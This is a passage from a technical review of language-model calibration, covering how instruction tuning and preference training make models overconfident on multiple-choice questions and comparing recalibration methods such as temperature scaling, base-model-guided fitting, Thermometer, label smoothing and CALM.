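Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the miscalibration at a threshold of 1/|E|. For birthdays that never appear in the training data, the misclassification rate is about 0.5, because the model has no data to learn them from. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct one, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 99.7% of the time when it states a date. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its outputs would no longer match the distribution of the training text,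 and δ could be large. The theorem assumes the training text contains no errors, so real models may do worse.

Calibration is harder to maintain in longer answers. An answer letter is one token that follows a question written by a person, but in a longer answer the model also has to predict what follows its own words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares the entropy of the text that models generate with their negative log-likelihood on human text. The two should be equal for a calibrated model, but entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer, while the quality of the text falls. In models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, errors accumulated at a similar rate regardless of size. Even a large model that is well calibrated on answer letters may therefore be poorly calibrated over a paragraph.

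Language models can also be calibrated on questions without answer options. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned models on a set of open-ended questions. Every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty. This is encouraging, but picking the best of several measures after seeing the results makes a low ECE more likely.

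## How instruction tuning and preference training change calibration

A well-calibrated base model may become less well calibrated after post-training. In an early test, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* plots GPT-4's calibration on the same part of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI describes the base model as highly calibrated and concludes that post-training significantly harmed its calibration.

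Post-training does not seem to have made GPT-4 less capable. The base and post-trained versions did about equally well on average on a set of multiple-choice exams, and post-training greatly raised accuracy on TruthfulQA. Post-training therefore probably changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. OpenAI says post-training included RLHF but gives no details of the data or method, so we can't tell from the plots which stage changed the calibration.

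Developers have rarely published such comparisons since. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. These documents give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration figure. The review is not a complete survey, so it may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders can make the comparison themselves only when a developer releases both the base and the post-trained version of a model.

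### Six models before and after post-training

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, then tested the post-trained version, first with the same prompt and then in its chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained, chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
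|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

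With the prompt unchanged, post-training tripled the average ECE, and switching to the chat format added another 0.027. The chat format is therefore a minor cause. It raises ECE partly because models are more confident in answers that appear as their own. Average ECE rose even though every model became more accurate, which leaves less room for overconfidence. The average Brier score also worsened, from 0.153 to 0.232, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

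The comparison across rows seems fair because the base models' Brier scores, like the post-trained models', appear to cover only the top answer, despite the stated method. Gemma 3 4B's base version has a score of 0.197. If that were an average over all four options, it would be worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by giving every option 0.25, which is hard to believe of a fairly well-calibrated model that gets half the questions right.

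Within each family, the larger post-trained model has the lower ECE, but it is also more accurate, which lowers its maximum ECE. Dividing each model's ECE in the chat format by this maximum, which is one minus its accuracy, gives 54% and 53% for the two Llama models, 89% and 82% for the Qwen3 models, and about 100% and 96% for the Gemma models. By this measure, family matters much more than size. Gemma 3 27B had an average confidence of about 0.99 but got a quarter of the questions wrong. Developers use different post-training recipes, which may explain why the Llama models did so much better.

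*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to their post-trained versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. Every post-trained model had a higher average ECE than its base model across seven tasks, including MMLU, logical reasoning and classifying film reviews. As the models got larger, the difference in accuracy between the two versions shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

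Adding five solved examples to the prompt greatly improved the base models' calibration but made little difference to the post-trained ones. Part of this contrast comes from how He and colleagues measured confidence. They used a letter's probability among all tokens, without renormalising over the answer letters, so a base model that gave the letters little probability looked underconfident until examples showed it the format. The comparison therefore partly measures how readily a model replies with a letter. Without examples, the post-trained model had a lower ECE than the base model on some tasks.

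### Instruction tuning or preference training?

Published models have usually been through both stages, so comparing them with their base models doesn't show how much each stage changed calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained LLaMA 7B one stage at a time and measured ECE along the way. For instruction tuning, they used either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. Alpaca contains instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, while OpenAssistant contains conversations that volunteers wrote.

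They trained models on each dataset in two ways: updating all the weights, and using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. They then tested the models on MMLU, on predicting the next token of ordinary text, and on predicting the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia articles.

Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, most of all when all the weights were updated on Alpaca. The model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA after one epoch, but its ECE rose quickly over the next two. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training went on. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so it can't explain the changes in calibration.

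The rise in ECE with each further epoch looks like overfitting. Carrell and colleagues saw the same thing when an image classifier trained repeatedly on the same pictures. Zhu and colleagues attribute the greater harm from Alpaca to its lack of variety. When they plotted numerical representations of the responses, those from Alpaca formed dense clusters, while those from OpenAssistant were more evenly spread. This is suggestive, but a machine wrote Alpaca and people wrote OpenAssistant, and they probably also differ in tone, length and difficulty. The success of LoRA fits a related explanation, in which narrow training data overwrite features that the model learned in pretraining. A model that has lost some of these features may be worse at distinguishing questions it can answer from questions it can't.

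Zhu and colleagues then trained the Alpaca-tuned model with RLHF for three epochs, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. ECE did not rise significantly. They concluded that RLHF may not further harm the calibration of an already instruction-tuned model.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B on open questions answered in full sentences: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version with both instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Their theory had suggested this result. Instruction tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining, but the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from a model trained to maximise a reward.

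| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Preference training | PPO, with LoRA | DPO |
| Questions | MMLU, ordinary text, names in Wikipedia | trivia and maths, without options |
| Confidence | probability of one token | share of sampled answers with the same meaning |
| Stage that did most harm | instruction tuning | preference training |

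Several differences could reconcile these results. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for their PPO training. LoRA had already prevented most of the harm from instruction tuning, and it may have done the same for PPO. They also started PPO from the worst-calibrated of their instruction-tuned models, so there was less room for calibration to get worse.

Measured calibration can also depend on whether we use the probabilities of tokens or of meanings. Suppose a base model answers a question about France's capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" equally often, and instruction tuning teaches it to say "The capital is Paris" every time. The probability that the first token is "The" rises from one third to one, but the share of answers that mean Paris stays the same. Instruction tuning could therefore appear to harm calibration when we measure tokens, even if it leaves the probabilities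 of meanings unchanged. Token probabilities may also overstate the damage from post-training in general.

The theory doesn't guarantee that instruction tuning preserves calibration either. A proper loss favours calibration only on text like the training data, and only if the model doesn't overfit. A model trained for three epochs on a small set of synthetic instructions and then tested on exam questions meets neither condition.

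He and colleagues measured the effects of both stages on the same questions. For LLaMA 7B, they tested versions released by the AlpacaFarm project after instruction tuning and after further PPO training. Average confidence on MMLU rose at each stage, regardless of how accuracy changed. They also instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B themselves, and its confidence rose too. Together, these studies suggest that either stage can make a model overconfident, and that the data, the number of epochs and the training method determine how much.

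### Learning the format or learning the answers

He et al. also tested whether a model can learn to reply in the right format without losing its calibration. They used LoRA to train LLaMA 13B to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, with answers in the form "(A)". One version learned only to produce the opening bracket, another only the letter after it, and a third both. They then tested all three on MMLU.

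Without examples, the version that had learned only the bracket had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence as the base model with five examples. The two versions that had learned the answer letters were overconfident. In this experiment, the overconfidence therefore came from learning the answers rather than the format. He et al. present this as a proof of concept, because a free-form reply has no bracket separating its format from its content.

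They attribute the overconfidence to each training question having a single correct answer, which pushes the model towards a probability of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining text also has just one next token at each position, yet base models learn to give several tokens a substantial probability when the context leaves the choice open. The difference between the two tasks may matter more. Judging whether two questions match is much easier than answering MMLU questions, so a confidence that suits the first task would be too high for the second.

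### Preference collapse

For preference training, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point to preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply W to reply L. A model that reflected their opinions would produce W in 70% of the cases where it produces one of the two. After RLHF or DPO, the model's share for W tends to be higher than this:

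p(W) / (p(W) + p(L)) > P(people prefer W to L)

Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. They found ECEs between 14.22% and 20.10% in preference-trained models with different architectures and training methods.

These figures show that the models were poorly calibrated, but the link to preference collapse is less certain. The training pairs are usually whole replies to a request, which may differ in tone, length and accuracy. It isn't obvious that favouring one reply too strongly should make a model favour one of four letters too strongly. Overfitting during instruction tuning would also produce overconfident letter probabilities. The link would be supported more directly if the models with the most extreme preferences between replies also had the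 most overconfident letter probabilities.

### Rewards for confident replies

Another possible cause is the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and added random confidence scores such as "Confidence: 9", either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When they gave a reward model two copies of the same reply, it consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was the worse one of its pair. When they attached high scores to the worse replies and low scores to the better ones, the reward model ranked many more of the worse replies first.

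They also asked language models to answer general-knowledge questions and state their confidence from 0 to 10. Two instruction-tuned models gave a wide range of scores, but the versions with further PPO or DPO training mostly gave scores near the top. Across six datasets, PPO generally raised accuracy, but it also raised the ECE of the stated confidence and lowered its AUROC, meaning that the models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely and was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

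Leng and colleagues supported their explanation by training the reward model to favour high confidence scores only on good replies and low ones on bad replies. PPO with this reward model gave better-calibrated scores. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the rest of the training was similar, and in one comparison they kept the same prompts and changed only the reward model.

However, their ordinary PPO models also became less well calibrated, even though they did not have to state a confidence during training. The reward model's bias towards high confidence scores can't have affected them directly. Perhaps the bias extends to an assured tone in general, and the language models learned this tone and later applied it to their confidence scores.

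A reward for writing "Confidence: 9" makes the token "9" more likely, but it doesn't determine whether the answer letter B should have a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Leng and colleagues' findings therefore explain overconfident language better than they explain the plots for GPT-4 or the table of six models, both of which use the probabilities of answer letters.

### When preference training acts like a lower temperature

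Even a reward model with no bias at all can lead to overconfidence, as a simple model of preference training shows. The calculations below are new and do not come from the cited papers. They start from a standard formula that He and colleagues give in an appendix. RLHF usually maximises

average reward − b × KL(p_new, p_base)

The second term is the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and b sets its strength. Here p_base stands for the reference copy, which in practice has usually been through instruction tuning. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, the best possible probabilities are

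p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/b)

Training adds r(y)/b to each answer's logit. When b is small, the penalty is weak and the logits change more. DPO has the same solution in theory. Real training may stop well before it reaches this solution, so the formula indicates the direction of the change better than its size.

Preference collapse follows directly. Suppose two replies start out equally probable and 70% of people prefer the first. A reward model trained in the usual way on these preferences scores the first reply higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With b = 1, the language model would then produce the first reply 70% of the time. With b = 0.1, the difference in logits becomes 8.5 and the odds rise to about 4,800 to 1, so the language model almost always produces the majority's choice even though the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly.

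Now consider a question with a fixed list of answers. Suppose the reward is higher for answers that the reference copy already considers more probable, in the exact form

r(y) = c × log p_base(y)

for some positive number c. This is less artificial than it may look. Developers often build the reward model from the instruction-tuned language model, so both are likely to favour the same answers. Substituting this reward into the formula gives

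p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + c/b)

Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is the same as changing the temperature, so preference training has the effect of a temperature of 1/(1 + c/b). When c = b, the temperature is 0.5, and probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.85, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. If the original 0.60 was well calibrated, the model is now overconfident by 25 percentage points. Dividing the new logits by 1 + c/b, here 2, restores the original probabilities.

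A single temperature can completely undo the change only if the reward has this form, with the same c for all questions, plus a constant that may vary between questions but not between answers to the same question. Other rewards leave an error whose size depends on the reward.

A common choice is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many benchmarks score models this way, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, following Kalai and colleagues, that guessing then scores better than answering "I don't know". If the reference copy is calibrated and the model has no other information about which answer is right, the expected reward for each answer equals its original probability. The table shows the result for questions with two options and b = 0.5.

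| Confidence before | Confidence after | Temperature that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.991 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.43 |

The model becomes overconfident at every level, although the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. No single temperature corrects all four rows, but 1.87 comes close. It would restore 0.80 exactly, and would give 0.61 instead of 0.60 and 0.97 instead of 0.99. If the reward treats all questions alike, it may therefore matter little that the change doesn't match the simple form perfectly.

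It matters more when the effect differs between subjects. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, half on history and half on law, with a calibrated confidence of 0.80 on all of them. The reward is the same for both answers to a history question, so c is 0 for history, while c equals b for law. After training, confidence is still 0.80 on history but has risen to 0.94 on law. The temperature with the lowest loss is 1.61, which lowers confidence to 0.70 on history and 0.85 on law. With the two subjects in separate bins, ECE was 0.071 before temperature scaling and is 0.073 after it, because the scaling reduces the error on law but adds about as much on history, where there was none before.

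A reward can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its original probability. If it adds the same amount to the logit of option A on every question, vector scaling can correct the shift with an offset for A, but temperature scaling can't because it has no offsets. If the reward lifts one answer above another, no temperature can restore their original order. The new order may well be better, as when a model stops repeating a common misconception.

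Lowering the temperature never changes a model's top answer, so if accuracy changes, post-training has done more than lower the temperature. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison with the same plain prompt, accuracy rose in all six pairs, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points. None fits the simple case exactly, though instruction tuning may have caused some of the change. The best temperature for a post-trained model can also differ greatly between tasks, as He and colleagues note, which is what we would expect if c varies between kinds of question.

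## Recalibrating instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions

If post-training mostly acts like a lower temperature, dividing the logits by the right number should restore most of the lost calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in a quick experiment on models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked very poorly calibrated on three evaluations, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on all three. On a two-option question, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and a confidence of 0.80 to 0.64.

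The result is encouraging because the same temperature worked for every evaluation. It also fits an earlier finding that RLHF models had gender-bias scores close to those of a base model run at a lower temperature. But Kadavath and colleagues show the result only as curves, without ECE values, so we can't tell how much error remained. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't fix.

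### Does one temperature fit every task?

He and colleagues tried the same temperature on Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model from a different developer. It cut average ECE across the 57 subjects of MMLU from 0.174 to 0.112. In professional law, ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.077. But calibration got worse in 15 subjects, nearly all of which had started better than average. In marketing, for example, the model was already close to calibrated, so lowering its confidence made it underconfident and raised ECE from 0.065 to 0.178.

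Scaling with a temperature fitted on the wrong data can be worse than not scaling at all. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four post-trained models on a mixture of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a medical exam and two science benchmarks. They fitted one temperature on questions from the same mixture and another on different data, apparently the Alpaca instructions.

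| Model | ECE, uncorrected | T from same mixture | ECE | T from other data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

Temperature scaling worked well for all four models when the temperature was fitted on matching data. When it was fitted on general instructions, scaling made two of the models worse, because the fitted temperature was below 1 and raised confidence that was already too high. This is a harsh test, since moving from general instructions to exam questions changes the format as well as the subject. Moving from one multiple-choice benchmark to another may do less harm. Even with matching data, the best temperatures ranged from 1.42 to 6.44, so a temperature of 2.5 would have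 been too high for Vicuna and far too low for Mistral.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one variable directly causes another, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. They then rescaled the saved logits of two instruction-tuned models, and the effect again depended on the model. Gemma 4 31B's ECE and Brier score fell as the temperature rose, so it had been overconfident. Qwen2.5 72B started with a lower ECE and changed less.

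The main problem in that study was that models answered "yes" too often, which temperature scaling could not fix because it never changes an answer. Across twelve models, they wrongly reported a direct cause for 40% of pairs with only an indirect link and 28% of pairs with neither an indirect nor a reversed link. Adding an offset against "yes", as in Platt scaling, could change some of these answers, but fitting the offset requires labelled pairs.

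### Using the base model as a guide

Recalibrating by fitting a new temperature for each task requires labelled questions, which may be scarce. With only five, the fit depends heavily on luck. A model with 70% accuracy gets all five right about 17% of the time, and the fitted temperature then falls towards zero. He et al. therefore fitted the temperature to the probabilities of the corresponding base model, which give more information about each question than a single right or wrong answer does.

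The method starts with five solved questions from the task and arranges them in all 120 orders. In each order, the first four questions and their answers serve as examples, and the base and post-trained models each give probabilities for the options of the fifth. The method chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prompts include the correct answers to the examples, but the method doesn't use the fifth question's answer to score either model.

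In the earlier example where post-training acts like a temperature of 0.5, this method would find the correct temperature of 2 from a single question, even if the model got that question wrong. The base model must be well calibrated, though, because the method copies any error in the base model's confidence.

The table shows He and colleagues' results for Llama 2 Chat 70B, averaged over the 57 MMLU subjects. Kernel density estimation, a smoothed version of histogram binning, estimates accuracy at each confidence level from examples with similar confidence.

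| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | |
| Kernel density estimation, five questions | 0.232 | 39 |
| Temperature fitted to five correct answers | 0.150 | 23 |
| Temperature of 2.5 for every subject | 0.112 | 15 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | 0.096 | 8 |

The small advantage of the base-model method over the fixed temperature is uncertain because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.10. The comparison is more reliable for professional law, which has over 1,500 questions. There, fitting to the base model gave an ECE of 0.048, compared with 0.077 for the fixed temperature and 0.266 for the fit to five answers.

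In four subjects, including electrical engineering, fitting the temperature to the base model gave exactly the same ECE as fitting it to the correct answers. Both fits had probably reached a very high temperature, at which all four options are almost equally likely. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that matching the base model can push the temperature too high because the two models choose different answers to some questions.

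Suppose a post-trained model answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.95, and its base model answers them with a confidence of 0.80. The models agree on 80% of the questions, and both are right on 90% of those. When they disagree, the post-trained model is right 60% of the time and the base model 40%. Overall, the base model is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated, while the post-trained model is right 84% of the time.

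When the models disagree, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of only 0.20. Fitting the temperature to all the questions sets the post-trained model's average confidence to the base model's average probability for the same answers, 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68. The fitted temperature is 3.9, and the post-trained model becomes underconfident by 16 points. Luo and colleagues drop the questions on which the models disagree. On the rest, both models are right or wrong together, so the base model's confidence better indicates the post-trained model's accuracy. In the example, the temperature falls to 2.1 and the confidence rises to 0.80, only 4 points too low.

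This doesn't correct the differences between the two groups of questions. The post-trained model is now underconfident by 10 points where the models agree and overconfident by 20 where they disagree.

Luo and colleagues also state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This holds for two options but not always for more. Suppose the post-trained model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01. The best temperature is close to 1 because both models give the same two options nearly all the probability. Disagreement therefore causes the most harm when the models' probabilities differ widely.

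The method needs only questions from the task, not their correct answers. With a separate temperature for each MMLU subject, it reduced the average ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses labels, reduced it to 0.098. The two methods did about equally well, and the difference is too small to show that using labels is a disadvantage.

A different model's base version can also serve as the guide. Luo and colleagues used the Gemma 3 12B base model to calibrate GPT-4o on medical exam questions, and ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. They could not have used He and colleagues' original method because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model.

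*DiCal* (2026), a later method in the same line, reduced ECE further. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Luo and colleagues' method reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.078, and DiCal reduced it to 0.029. In a comparison of model sizes, the two methods reduced the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.238 to 0.051 and 0.024, respectively. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they reduced it only from 0.113 to 0.110 and 0.092, so a base model is not always enough to find a good correction.

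### Predicting the temperature

A different approach is to learn from tasks that already have labels. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict the right temperature for a new task from its questions alone. Thermometer's input is the language model's last internal representation of a question, just before the model computes its logits. It works as follows:

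1. The network outputs a positive number for every question in a task, and the average of these numbers is the task's temperature.
2. During training, the method applies each task's temperature to the model's logits and measures the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers. It adjusts the network to reduce this loss across all the training tasks, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1.
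3. For a new task, the network reads the unlabelled questions and averages its outputs in the same way.

If the outputs for three questions are 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, the temperature for all three is their average, 2.1. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the estimate more stable. Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per task calibrated language models better than one per question.

Thermometer leaves the language model's weights and top answers unchanged and makes it only about 0.5% slower. A version trained for Llama 2 Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter model. But Thermometer depends on the new task resembling some of its training tasks. If the language model is overconfident in a way that doesn't appear in any of those tasks, Thermometer has no examples from which to learn the correction.

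*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for every token. We read only one token for a multiple-choice question, so each question gets its own temperature, which could correct opposite calibration errors on history and law.

The method is meant mainly for models trained with RLHF, and its training data are ordinary instructions and responses. It therefore needs no exam questions, but the temperatures must transfer to the multiple-choice format. Jin and colleagues' results show that a single temperature can transfer badly. A temperature that varies by token can adapt better.

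More flexible corrections are possible, but a large vocabulary limits their use. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so matrix scaling over all of them would need about 16 billion weights, twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model has. Vector scaling needs only a multiplier and an offset for each token, so *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* includes it as a comparison. Either method would need few parameters if it were applied only to the four answer letters.

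### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Developers can also try to preserve calibration during instruction tuning instead of correcting the model afterward. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, instruction-tuned three base models on three datasets, with and without label smoothing. They moved 10% of the target probability from the correct next token to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The table gives ECE on MMLU without and then with smoothing.

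| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every case, and accuracy changed by only −0.8 to +1.1 percentage points. Unlike temperature scaling, smoothing needs no multiple-choice questions. The same trained model was also better calibrated on two other benchmarks.

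The reason smoothing works so well on answer letters is less clear. With Llama 3's vocabulary, smoothing sets the target for a correct letter B to about 0.9 and the target for each of the other letters to less than one in a million. A model that matched these targets would still give B a probability of almost 1 after renormalising over the four letters, so matching them can't by itself explain the benefit. Smoothing also penalises large differences between logits in general, and Huang and colleagues argue that it helps the model keep more varied internal features. Either effect could make the model's confidence more moderate on unfamiliar questions.

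Smoothing helped less for Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters than for the 8-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation, because it is small, has an even larger vocabulary and was extremely overconfident. They attribute its overconfidence to Gemma 2's cap on logits, but a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

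The benefit extends beyond the languages in the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested similar models on translations of MMLU into 42 languages. These are their averages for tuning on OpenHermes, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 (32.6%) | 0.317 (37.2%) | 0.044 (37.0%) |
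| Mistral 7B | 0.041 (35.4%) | 0.053 (37.2%) | 0.043 (37.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 (43.1%) | 0.071 (43.9%) | 0.032 (43.8%) |

In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose after ordinary tuning while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence without any Yoruba examples.

The gains were smaller on a harder benchmark in 29 languages, with up to ten options per question. For models tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing reduced ECE from 0.132 to 0.113 for Mistral 7B, but only from 0.159 to 0.153 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models were already poorly calibrated on this benchmark before tuning, with ECEs of 0.150 and 0.143 respectively, so tuning can't have caused most of the error.

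### Retraining after preference training

Label smoothing acts during instruction tuning, but many available models have already been through preference training. Xiao and colleagues proposed further fine-tuning for such models. They first train on questions from the relevant domain, which reduces overconfidence by teaching the model more about the subject. As training raises accuracy further, the model leaves what they call the calibratable regime, and low ECE becomes harder to maintain. They then add a term to the loss that pulls the confidence in each bin towards the bin's accuracy. They report that this calibration-aware fine-tuning restores calibration without reducing performance.

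Jin and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, got much worse results from it. They compared it with their own method, CALM, which trains the model's weights together with a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The multipliers and offsets are the parameters of vector scaling, but CALM sets them by maximising the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. By itself, this would make every option equally likely, so CALM also requires the weights to keep the ordinary training loss close to its minimum.

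In each round, CALM trains a copy of the model for 20 steps to estimate how low the loss could go. It then updates the real model in a direction that raises entropy, and adds a correction if that direction doesn't also bring the loss close enough to the estimate. Without this link between raising entropy and lowering the loss, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 25.8%, about the level of guessing. The next table shows ECE and accuracy on the multiple-choice mixture after training on either Alpaca or questions from the mixture.

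| Model | Uncorrected | Calibration-aware, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Calibration-aware, same mixture | CALM, same mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 (66.8%) | 0.171 (64.1%) | 0.105 (64.5%) | 0.241 (71.7%) | 0.175 (68.1%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 (44.7%) | 0.175 (42.2%) | 0.038 (45.0%) | 0.239 (56.4%) | 0.038 (45.7%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 (59.7%) | 0.181 (62.5%) | 0.088 (59.0%) | 0.237 (69.4%) | 0.086 (62.2%) |
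| Mistral 7B | 0.335 (59.8%) | 0.204 (49.3%) | 0.082 (51.6%) | 0.245 (67.2%) | 0.253 (60.9%) |

When trained on Alpaca, CALM improved the calibration of all four models, whereas a temperature fitted on other data had worsened it for two of them. But Mistral's accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points. A version of CALM with one multiplier and one offset for all tokens kept Mistral's accuracy at 59.9% but left its ECE at 0.314, so much of Mistral's calibration gain came with changed answers. Llama also lost an average of about 6 points on five general benchmarks.

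The results for Llama and Mistral are also unstable. Over three runs, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, so the 0.082 in the table came from a better-than-average run. Jin and colleagues also appear to have chosen CALM's learning rates, from up to 12 combinations, using the same test scores they report. This makes the results look better than they would on new questions. Choosing the settings also relied on labelled exam questions, even when the training did not.

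Temperature scaling has a clear advantage when trained on the same mixture. The fitted temperatures in the first table reduced ECE to between 0.022 and 0.059, lower than CALM for every model. They also took less than a minute to fit, while CALM took about two hours on one GPU. CALM did raise accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do.

The comparison may be unfair to calibration-aware fine-tuning, because Jin and colleagues gave its calibration term only a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary loss in their multiple-choice experiments. The method may therefore have acted almost like plain fine-tuning, which would explain why accuracy and overconfidence rose together. Implementation details may also explain why their label smoothing results differ from Huang and colleagues'. Jin and colleagues set the amount of smoothing from the accuracy in each confidence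 bin, and training on the same mixture cut accuracy on the five general benchmarks by about 14 points.

### What each method requires

| Method | Data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | none | answer probabilities |
| Temperature scaling | labelled questions from the task | answer probabilities |
| He and colleagues | five solved questions from the task | answer probabilities, and those of its base model |
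| Luo and colleagues | unlabelled questions from the task | answer probabilities, and those of a base model |
| Thermometer | labelled questions from other tasks, unlabelled ones from the new task | logits and internal representations |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | instructions and responses | logits and internal representations |
| Label smoothing | instructions and responses | weights, during instruction tuning |
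| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | labelled questions from the domain | weights |
| CALM | training examples with answers, held-out inputs without them | weights |

With a few hundred labelled questions from the task, ordinary temperature scaling is hard to improve on. Without labels, Luo and colleagues' method is the most practical of the methods with published figures for this problem, and the easiest to use with a commercial model. It needs only the probabilities of the answer letters from that model, and a list of the most probable tokens is enough if it includes every answer letter.

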